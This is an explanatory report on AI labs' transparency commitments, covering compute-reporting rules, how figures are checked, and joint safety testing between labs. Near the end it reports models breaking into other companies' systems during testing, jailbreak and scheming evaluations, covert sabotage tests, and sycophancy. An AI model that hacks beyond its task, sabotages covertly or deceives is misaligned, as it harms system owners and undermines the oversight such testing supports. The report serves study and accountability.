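# Transparency and reciprocity commitments by private AI labs: compute reporting, joint research, and the release of models, code and data

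## What labs promise, to whom, and in return for what

The companies that build the largest AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, keep most of their work to themselves but promise to be open about some of it. A lab may promise to report how much computing power went into a model, to do research jointly with a government, a university or a competitor, or to release a model along with the code and data behind it. A pledge, a contract term or a legal requirement to do any of these things counts as a commitment if an outsider could check whether the lab did it. Some commitments are one-sided, while in reciprocal ones the lab gets something in return for its openness.

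### What goes into a model and what comes out

A lab needs data, code and compute to make a model. The data are the text, images, recordings and software the model learns from. The code cleans the data and runs the training. Compute is the work of specialised chips, often many thousands of them, running for weeks or months. Engineers measure training compute by counting the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train the model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication (FLOP/s is a speed, in operations per second).

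Training produces a very long list of learned numbers, called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Labs also save copies of the model's state at points during training, called checkpoints.

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the company's servers run the model's weights and the user sees only the answer. A lab that puts the weights online for anyone to download has released an open-weight model, whatever the licence and whatever else it publishes. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code, training data and intermediate checkpoints.

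*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, and training data and training compute were among the least disclosed topics. Scores varied widely even among developers that publish their models' weights. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Part of the fall in the overall average may reflect changes in method, since the team rewrote the questions and had to gather the information itself for six companies. But some developers did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025.

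### Reporting, joint research and release

A lab can report information about a model without releasing the model itself. The most common form of reporting is the model card, a document published with a model that states its intended use, evaluations, limits and risks. Labs can also report much earlier. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a lab could disclose before a training run begins: the expected dates, the expected FLOP, a description of the data, the location of the computing cluster, and how many weeks outside testers will get. Compute, quantity of data and capability tend to rise together in roughly known proportions, so readers can check several of these figures against each other and question any that don't fit.

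Joint research gives outsiders access to a lab's model or staff for an agreed purpose. The US government's main body for testing frontier models, the most advanced ones, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI evaluate their models before launch and to take part in other research. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had not seen. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that it can see what the models can do.

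Release means giving others the weights, code or dataset itself. A lab can correct a report or leave a research partnership, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Who gets to see it

A commitment to transparency is vague unless it specifies who will receive the information. A lab might disclose to the public, a regulator, a vetted researcher, or a rival, and each can do something different with the information.

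*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing what labs disclose according to who receives it. Government bodies would receive everything, including descriptions of current and upcoming training runs. Rival developers and vetted independent experts would receive safety test results, reports of accidents and near misses, and accounts of the safeguards, but nothing about how the lab builds its models. The proposal does not include the general public among the recipients. Kolt and colleagues concede that information about safeguards is hard to separate from information about capabilities, because a technique that makes a model behave as its makers intend is both.

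The EU similarly sorts information by recipient. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a documentation form that covers training compute and energy use. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the form marks whether each item is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build products on the model. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office receives its items on request. A lab can therefore fill in the form faithfully without journalists or university researchers learning anything from it.

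Information that reaches a government does not necessarily reach anyone else. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement. Kolt and colleagues also want the receiving agency to be independent, but the American agency's independence is open to doubt. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the administration had asked officials at CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed the practice of 13 organisations and concluded that voluntary commitments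 and recent laws increasingly favour disclosure in private, while public reporting remains patchy.

Labs can be hard to compare from their public reports. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied the first 24 reports that organisations filed under a voluntary G7 scheme. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some described a whole company while others also covered particular models, and the filers were unsure who their readers were meant to be.

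### From a blog post to a statute

The same promise can be much stronger or weaker depending on its form. The weakest forms are blog posts and executives' remarks, which a company can revise at any time. When Anthropic announced a deal with Australia, it wrote that it would share its findings on new model capabilities and risks with the country's AI Safety Institute and take part in joint safety evaluations.

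A joint pledge adds some embarrassment for any company that drops out. At the Seoul summit of 2024, sixteen firms pledged to assess the risks of their frontier models and to be publicly transparent about how they do it. Belfield quotes an exception that lets them withhold information if sharing it would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself, at least in the first instance, whether the exception applies. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023 and the accord of September 2026 are also joint pledges. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord's six signatories set their first deadlines only in December.

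Labs also make commitments in memoranda with governments, which carry less weight than they appear to. The memorandum between Anthropic and the Australian Government (2026) offers "technical exchanges and collaborations", which is vaguer than Anthropic's own post about it, and the parties state that they do not intend it to have legal effect. The UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is likewise "voluntary, not legally binding". A memorandum does add a named counterpart with reason to complain if the lab doesn't keep its commitments.

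A funder can make openness a condition of a grant or an award of computer time, and can tie payment to milestones, deliverables that each have a date, a responsible party and a test of completion. The European Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge, for example, gave start-ups time on public supercomputers and expected them to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings.

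A licence lets a lab set conditions for whoever uses its release. BigCode, an open collaboration that built a model for writing software, released the model under a licence that lists forbidden uses. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) states that anyone who passes on a modified version must impose the same or similar limits and supply a model card at least as good as the original. Such licences have no standard form. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that leading model releases still rely on terms their developers wrote themselves, and that the field has not settled how open-source principles apply to weights. The usual definition of open-source software, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, rules out any limit on the field of use, so a licence like BigCode's does not meet it.

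Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including where the datasets came from, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted works, and when they were used. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that this law has no exception for trade secrets, whereas California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic risk, do. A legal duty with such an exception can leave a lab as much discretion as a pledge does, at least on the points where the lab claims secrecy.

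### Three senses of reciprocity

People who call for reciprocity in AI may have different bargains in mind. One is an exchange with the state, in which a lab receives public money, data or computing time and owes openness in return. Such bargains can be hard to identify. The Australian memorandum rules one out, since it gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulation. Hattingh notes that California could defend AB 2013, which looks like a plain command, as an exchange of disclosure for the right to sell in the state. The argument is weaker for models already on the market before the law took effect, because the law applies retroactively to 2022 and developers cannot undo sales they have already made.

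Kolt and colleagues propose that when rival developers share safety information, only those that contribute should receive any. This gives a lab a reason to join and prevents others from using its disclosures without making their own. Competition law complicates such exchanges, because companies that privately share sensitive commercial information may look like a cartel. Belfield suggests limiting the exchanges to what is necessary and routing them through a third party or a government process.

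Reciprocity can also apply to users. A share-alike licence lets anyone build on a work if they release the result on the same terms. Programmers call this copyleft, and *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) distinguishes weak and strong forms. Weak copyleft would require a model builder to share only the parts they modified, whether data, model or training code. Strong copyleft would arguably cover the whole product, including new training data that the builder may have no right to publish.

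Share-alike licences have gaps when applied to AI. The duty to share begins when somebody distributes the work, and *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) observes that a company which keeps its model in-house and sells only the answers never triggers it. It is also uncertain whether a model counts as a derivative of its training data, a problem that *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) raised. These licences also rest on copyright, which requires a human author. Courts have not settled whether model weights qualify, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) considers it unlikely. If they do not, a share-alike clause on weights may bind only those who have accepted it as a contract.

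### Why be open, and why not

Researchers tend to want disclosure so that they can check a lab's results. A test score means little if the test questions were in the training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with its tests. Without the data and the test methods, outsiders have to take the lab's results on trust.

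Accountability is the reason for disclosure that carries the most weight in law and politics. If a lab states before training what it expects a model to be able to do and who will test it, anyone can later compare that statement with what happened. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, makes a broader case in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), its submission to the court now considering AB 2013. It argues that large technology companies control what people can know about systems that shape public information, and that disclosure laws weaken that control. Hattingh adds that nobody needs to know in advance which facts will matter. For example, people have found out that an ingredient was toxic only after it appeared on the label.

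The argument from competition is that a start-up that can download good weights does not have to pay for its own training run, and a business customer that can compare suppliers' practices can choose between them.

The first objection, that openness destroys trade secrets, is also about competition. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, calling training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The worry is reasonable in general, since a rival that learns a lab's training compute learns something about its costs. It is more doubtful that a high-level summary of training data reveals how to build a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published theirs. The trial court refused to suspend the law, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. The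 appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026, and Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reported that it had published no decision ten days later.

The objection that disclosure enables misuse applies most strongly to weights, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards and run the model without a company monitoring it. Reports carry a similar but smaller risk, since a detailed account of a lab's security would help a thief. Belfield proposes splitting the disclosure, so that the lab tells the public whether its security meets its commitments and tells the government exactly what the measures are. This works for facts but not for weights, which are either available for download or not.

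Legal exposure is another reason for labs to hold back, though companies seldom cite it themselves. Belfield mentions the allegation that some labs don't disclose their data sources because a list could reveal copyrighted material and serve as evidence in a lawsuit. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Making a promise can also create legal risk. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before they make voluntary commitments, and to check that these agree with what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

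## Reporting compute: what is counted, how, and who can check it

Labs can calculate training compute in two ways, and they can disagree about which operations count as training. A reader needs to know both choices to interpret a reported figure.

### Two ways to calculate it

One method starts from the model. A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (a single number in the weights) takes part in about six operations: two while the model predicts the next token, and four while the training software works out how to correct the prediction. This gives a rule of thumb:

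training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

The peak is the chip's theoretical top speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach, which is well below 100% because they sit idle while data arrives or other chips finish their work. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At an assumed 40% utilisation, 10,000 of these chips would need about 910,000 seconds, or ten and a half days, to train the same 40-billion-parameter model.

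The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either formula, and their worked examples show how estimates can go wrong. Tokens count each time the model is trained on them, so 61 billion tokens used 164 times enter the formula as about 10 trillion. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to compute. One model with 1.7 billion parameters took about five times as much compute as one with 3.8 billion, because it was trained on eleven times as much text.

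The weak point of the hardware method is utilisation. For one model, the Commission took the chip-hours from a model card (370,000 on H100s) but assumed 50% utilisation, which gave 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 35%, the estimate would have been 4.6 × 10²³. The parameter method suits "dense" models, which use all of their parameters on every token, but many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of them at a time. A lab that put the full parameter count of such a model into the formula would overstate its compute several times over.

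### Which operations belong in the total

Before the final training run, a lab trains many smaller models to choose its settings, and some larger runs fail. Suppose the experiments and failed runs behind the 40-billion-parameter model took twice as much compute as the final run. They would add 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the final run's 3.6 × 10²⁴, for a total of about 1.1 × 10²⁵. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. This model would cross that threshold only if the experiments and failed runs were counted.

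The guess of twice the final run fits one of the two cost breakdowns that companies gave Wan and colleagues, but not the other. IBM spent $2 million on the final pre-training run of a small model and $4 million on searching for good settings, post-training and related experiments, a ratio of two to one. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, spent about $6 million on compute and $1.5 million on research and development, so its second figure was only a quarter of its first. With Writer's ratio, the example model would total only 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. However, these ratios compare dollars rather than FLOP, and IBM's $4 million includes some post-training that belongs in the total under any sensible rule.

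The Commission mostly chose the smaller total. Its general principle is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data (training text written by another model). If a lab generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It must also count the compute used to produce any existing weights that it started from or merged into the model.

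Labs may leave out compute used for safety tests and other evaluations, for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, and for exploratory research that helped only by teaching the staff something. The last exclusion would probably remove most of the 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example, keeping the model below the threshold. Failed runs are less clear. The exclusion seems to apply if the lab learned a lesson and discarded the weights, but if it restarted from one of the failed run's checkpoints, the compute up to that checkpoint counts.

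Labs may also leave out the compute that trained a "parent" model used for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The distilled model can inherit abilities that took far more compute to produce than its own total includes. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that every such definition gives labs an incentive to choose designs that comply on paper but defeat the purpose of the count.

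The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A lab that follows this rule and honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold.

### Testing one company's figures

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published enough in 2024 for a reader to check its figures against each other. According to Wan and colleagues, it disclosed 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity use, and emissions of between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

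The test needs two assumptions, neither of which comes from AI21. One is that each chip actually achieved 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The other is that each chip accounted for 1.4 kilowatts of power, including its share of cooling and other overheads. Then:

- 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 1.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 417,000 chip-hours
- 417,000 chip-hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 583,000 kWh

This is inside the disclosed range, near the bottom.

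The assumptions describe an H100 at about 40% utilisation, but AI21 may well have used an older chip. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) lists Jurassic-2 as the model AI21 reported on. AI21 released Jurassic-2 in March 2023, when H100s were only starting to reach customers. The previous Nvidia chip, the A100, would achieve about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 50% utilisation, so the job would take 1.1 million chip-hours. The disclosed electricity use would then average 0.51 to 0.68 kilowatts per chip, which is plausible for a chip rated at 0.4 kilowatts plus overheads.

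So the figures are consistent under either assumption. A tenfold error in one of them is unlikely, but an error of 50% could easily go unnoticed. AI21 may have calculated both figures from the same log of chip-hours, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

AI21's carbon figure is much less precise. Dividing it by the electricity used gives a range from about 3 grams per kilowatt-hour, which only an almost carbon-free supply could achieve, to 400 or more, which is typical of gas-fired power. AI21 either did not know how clean its electricity was or chose not to give a narrower range.

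AI21 stopped reporting energy and carbon figures in 2025, along with its compute figure. The 2025 index covered a different model, Jamba 1.6, so the company did not retract its earlier figures. But there is now only one data point for its use of compute, which is not enough to show how that use is changing.

### What a full report contains

The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks nine questions about compute. Wan and colleagues ask each developer to disclose:

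- the compute used in the final training run
- the compute used to build the model as a whole, including experiments
- how long the final run took
- the type and number of chips
- who provided the computing power
- the energy used
- the carbon emitted
- the clean water used
- how the company divides its compute among the teams that build and release the model

The hardware formula uses the duration and the hardware, and the energy figure gives a rough check on the result. With the provider's name, a regulator knows whose records to request. The list omits utilisation, as well as the parameter and token counts that the other formula needs (the index covers model size and data size elsewhere). If a lab gave all nine answers but did not explain how it had counted, readers would still not know whether its figure included distillation and synthetic data.

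Only IBM and Writer earned all nine points in 2025. DeepSeek earned four, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Nine of the 13 companies named their compute provider, but no other question got an answer from more than half of them. A developer can earn a point without reporting a figure, because the index also gives credit to one that says it lacks the information and names the company that has it.

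Environmental figures need particular care because they can depend on the accounting method. Meta reported that training its Llama 4 models caused 1,999 tonnes of emissions based on the electricity grids where the data centres are, and zero when it counted the clean and renewable energy it matched to its electricity use.

### Present duties

Two EU lines and one Californian line now depend on training compute, and each has its own counting rule.

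| Rule | Line | What counts | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate text, speech, or images or video from text | Compute that directly changes the model's parameters | Documentation that includes compute, training time and energy, for authorities on request |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | All compute that adds to the model's capabilities, minus the exclusions described above | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, plus evaluations, incident reports and security |
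| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | A published transparency report and, from large developers, a safety framework, but no compute figure |

Crossing the 10²³ FLOP line only indicates that a model is general-purpose. The Commission does not consider a model general-purpose if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech. The 10²⁵ line has more force, since a developer must estimate its total before the main run starts and notify the Commission if it expects to cross the line. In the notice, the developer gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the figure. A developer whose estimate is below the line must keep counting, because later fine-tuning adds to the same total.

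According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider too, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company often cannot know that figure because the original developer never published it. In that case, if the original model poses systemic risk, the company can use a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations as the threshold instead.

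Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the entire documentation duty if they meet certain conditions and the model does not pose systemic risk. For these models, the exemption removes the only legal duty to record how much compute was used in training, which the downloadable weights do not show. Lawmakers presumably granted it because they considered such releases transparent already.

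SB 53 is less detailed. It seems to exclude preliminary experiments, since it refers to the original training run, and it does not mention synthetic data or distillation. It counts integer operations, so a developer can't get below the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. The example model, at 3.6 × 10²⁴ or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is far below California's threshold by any counting method.

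Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a US federal law with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The law would apply only to companies that also have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. These financial tests would exempt a small company that crossed the compute threshold, and a company would find it harder to adjust its revenue than its method of counting FLOP.

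The federal government once required companies to report compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a more detailed reporting rule that the Commerce Department had proposed under it never took effect.

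Very little of what developers report about compute reaches the public. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers send their EU notices through a confidential filing system. They must publish a summary of their training data, but they don't have to publish how much compute they used. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep a public list of models with systemic risk, so an outsider may learn that a model was probably trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but not how much more.

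### Reporting before and during training

A lab could report its compute before a run begins, when the government still has time to prepare. Belfield argues that this would be little extra burden for the lab, because it has to work out the expected FLOP and the dates anyway before it spends so much money. Testing bodies could have staff free when training finished, and schools and employment services would have some warning too.

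Erben and colleagues set out a typical timeline for when a lab can estimate its training compute. Between three and twelve months before training, the lab knows the size of its cluster and has a rough design, but its compute estimate is very uncertain. Small-scale trials two to six weeks before the start make the estimate much better. In the last two weeks, the lab commits its chips to a final plan. Erben and colleagues recommend that labs give the first notice at this point, with fuller reports after training and again once the model is final.

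Under the EU's rule, a developer must give notice "without delay" and at most two weeks after it knows that it will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could complete a run of that size in about three days, so a notice filed at the two-week limit would arrive after training had ended. The rule gives advance warning only when the run is much larger than the threshold or the lab files early.

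A notice before training also can't contain much about risk, because the model does not exist yet. Erben and colleagues mention a partial remedy: having the lab predict the model's scores on certain tests, then comparing the predictions with the results. If the predictions are badly wrong, the lab does not understand its model well enough to be trusted with the next, larger one.

During training, the useful information is how the lab watches for unexpected abilities. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to continue developing a model only if they judged that the remaining risks would stay below their own thresholds. Belfield wants them to explain how they would determine this, since nobody can predict a model's abilities perfectly from its inputs. An outsider probably could not check such an explanation without access to the training run.

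### Who can check a figure

The easiest check is to compare two estimates of the same figure. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require one from each of the two formulas. They would treat only a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules, because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two.

That tolerance is much wider than the 30% error the law allows. A lab that used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported 8 × 10²⁴ would exceed the law's limit but still be off by less than a factor of two. The comparison can catch a careless or grossly dishonest lab, but not one that understates its total just enough to stay under a threshold. And since the lab supplies all the inputs, it could, with enough effort, falsify them so that they agree.

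Energy data offer a partly independent way to estimate compute. A regulator can work backwards from a data centre's electricity use to chip-hours, and from there to FLOP. The AI21 example shows how much the result depends on the type of chip and the overheads. A data centre also uses power for experiments and for answering customers' questions, so its total electricity use gives only an upper limit on the compute used in any one training run.

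Cloud companies have better records. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the hardware on which labs train, and they already log how many chips each customer rents, and for how long, for billing. Erben and colleagues think regulators could use these logs to tell a large training run from other work and to estimate its size. However, the logs mainly give an upper limit on that size. A lab could also split a run between several cloud companies, and the check is much less useful where the lab and the cloud company belong to the same firm, as they do at Google.

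The legal obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the EU demand cloud records. The study therefore suggests a voluntary version, in which a lab asks its cloud company for a record and submits it as proof. This looks like the most practical proposal because it requires no new law and a lab that refused would have to explain why.

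A regulator also needs to detect runs that nobody reports. It could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering, or it could keep a map of large clusters. However, knowing who owns the chips does little to identify unreported runs. Meta announced in 2024 that it was buying 350,000 H100s, and that many chips working on a single run at 40% utilisation would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 hours. An employee who knows about an unreported run may be a better source than any map, and Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers.

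Outsiders without legal powers have to estimate training compute. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of AI models and their training compute. It uses the two formulas where a developer has published enough information, and otherwise reasons from hardware, spending or test scores. According to its documentation, its most confident estimates are accurate to within a factor of about three and the next grade to within about ten, with wider margins for the rest. Even in the most confident grade, an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ could mean anything from about 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵, on either side of the EU threshold. Such estimates are good for showing trends across hundreds of models but poor evidence of whether one company has broken the law. Wan and colleagues also found that the models with the highest estimated compute came from the developers that disclosed least about it, so the estimates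 are weakest where people most want them.

The EU has had the power to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. They also have no agreed technical standard to apply. The Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

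### Would a compute figure give away secrets?

Rivals can infer something about a lab's costs from a compute figure. If the lab reports the figure and the training dates before training begins, rivals could also estimate when the next model is coming and how good it will be. Belfield takes this concern seriously and recommends weighing it against the public benefit for each item reported.

For a model that is already on sale, the objection seems weak. Rivals can make their own estimates, and the large labs have more money and expertise for that than Epoch AI does. Publication would narrow a range they already have. They could not learn from the total how the lab chose its data or designed the model, which they would need to know to copy it. A data centre's location is also getting harder to keep secret. Belfield points out that satellite images can show a data centre's power supply, and that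 a cluster drawing a gigawatt makes economic sense only for training frontier models.

IBM and Writer answered all nine questions and kept selling their models, so disclosure is possible. But both companies train fairly small models for business customers, and the IBM model cost about $10 million in total, so they had less to lose than OpenAI or Google would. The objection is strongest for unannounced plans and for the split of compute between a lab's teams, since both reveal what the lab intends to do next. A lab could keep those private and still publish the compute used for its finished models.

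### How well compute predicts capability

The other common objection is that training compute no longer indicates much about a model's performance. It used to be a good guide. Erben and colleagues cite an analysis of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting the next token. But compute has never reliably predicted performance on a particular task, and several things have since weakened the link between compute and performance.

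Developers keep getting the same ability from less compute, so models trained at a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year. Post-training can improve a specific skill with little extra compute. Many recent models also "reason" at length before they answer, which uses a lot of compute per question but does not add to training compute. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have very different abilities.

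Defenders of compute thresholds reply that they need a measure that is available before a model exists. Test scores measure ability more directly, but they come only afterwards. Erben and colleagues would use compute only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer examination. They suggest raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because 10²⁵ also catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that pace the largest runs become ten times larger in about a year and a half. Because any fixed threshold will soon be out of date, Erben and colleagues also recommend a review twice a year.

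The EU's rules already allow for some mistakes in classifying models by compute, which the Commission calls an "imperfect proxy". The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence and cannot rely on the model's safeguards to make the case.

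These replies work reasonably well for a threshold that only decides which models get a closer look, but less well for verification. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, since the developer may have under-reported. But if better methods can produce the same result, regulators will need cloud records or a witness to tell an honest lab with a clever technique from a dishonest one.

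The objection that compute predicts a model's ability poorly matters least for public disclosure, because researchers need the figure to work out what a model cost, how much electricity it used, or whether they could afford to reproduce it.

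## Joint research between labs, governments and universities

A lab can report its compute without giving outsiders access to its models. But outside researchers have to run a model themselves to find out how it behaves under attack or whether it would deceive its users, and they sometimes need a version that the public never gets. Researchers at rival labs, government institutes and universities all need the lab's cooperation to do this.

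### What the partners have to agree on

The partners need a question that a result could answer. They could ask how often a model reveals a password that its operator told it to protect, which can be answered with a number, rather than whether the model is safe, which is too vague.

Researchers also need access suited to their question. An API, which lets their program send prompts to the lab's servers and receive the answers, is enough for the password question. To learn why the model complies, they might need the version from before the lab trained it to refuse requests, the filters around it, some of its training data, or a few hours with the engineers who built it.

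The conditions of the test are easy to overlook. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. In Meta's case, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the testing company Irregular had misconfigured the test and the model got onto the internet by mistake. OpenAI's incident also involved Irregular and closely resembled Anthropic's. A source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said that the internet access there was meant to make the test realistic, but that the two sides had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards and had different expectations.

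A partner who tests an unreleased model learns about the lab's plans, and one who breaks its safeguards learns how others could do the same. Contracts therefore usually require the partner to keep some information secret and let the lab review drafts before publication. The grounds on which the lab can object matter more than the length of the review. A lab that may object on any ground can block unfavorable results, but the partner can still publish them if the lab may remove only trade secrets and instructions for misuse.

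Rival labs also have to consider competition law. American courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint research project against its harms, but they are much harsher on competitors who agree to fix prices or limit what they sell. Two labs could probably share a test for dangerous biological knowledge without breaking competition law. Agreeing to delay their next models would be riskier because it is closer to limiting output, even if they do it for safety. Lawfare reports that labs generally fear cooperation will draw scrutiny from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, and that Anthropic has asked for clearer rules.

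### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic carried out the best-documented joint exercise between rivals. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic left out o3-pro because the model did not work with the API that Anthropic's testing tools were built for.

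The access was modest. OpenAI used the public API to test the Claude models and had neither their weights nor anything unreleased (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some "model-external" safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. These are filters outside a model that block certain requests or answers. The companies left in place the refusals they had trained into their models. A well-funded university group could have done much of this work with an ordinary account. The labs added the relaxed filters, their internal test suites, and permission to attack a competitor's product.

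OpenAI found that the Claude models followed an operator's instructions very well when a user tried to override them. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's own o3 all scored perfectly on the password test. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's trained refusals. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of factual questions, and their accuracy on the rest was still low, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made up more answers. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best in tests for scheming, in which a model might deceive people to pursue its own goal. Opus 4 did worse on these tests with step-by-step reasoning on than off.

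Some of the transcripts are more informative than the scores. In one, Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the user's message was a trick and that the correct reply was an empty line, but then gave away the password in its reply.

Anthropic's tests also pointed to weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, these included cooperation with harmful requests and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Both companies also used SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, and VentureBeat reports that the Claude models succeeded more often in it.

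These results do not rank the two companies. Human attackers had developed the override prompts against particular models, and OpenAI then reused the same prompts on Claude, so Claude's good result on them is partly to be expected, as OpenAI concedes. The results also came late, after OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August and was already telling readers that it had fewer faults than the older models tested.

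OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and wrote that common testing tools would make future rounds easier, but it gave no date for another round. Neither company seems to have published a second one, and press reports from a year later about their wider collaboration do not mention one.

### The three-lab collaboration of September 2026

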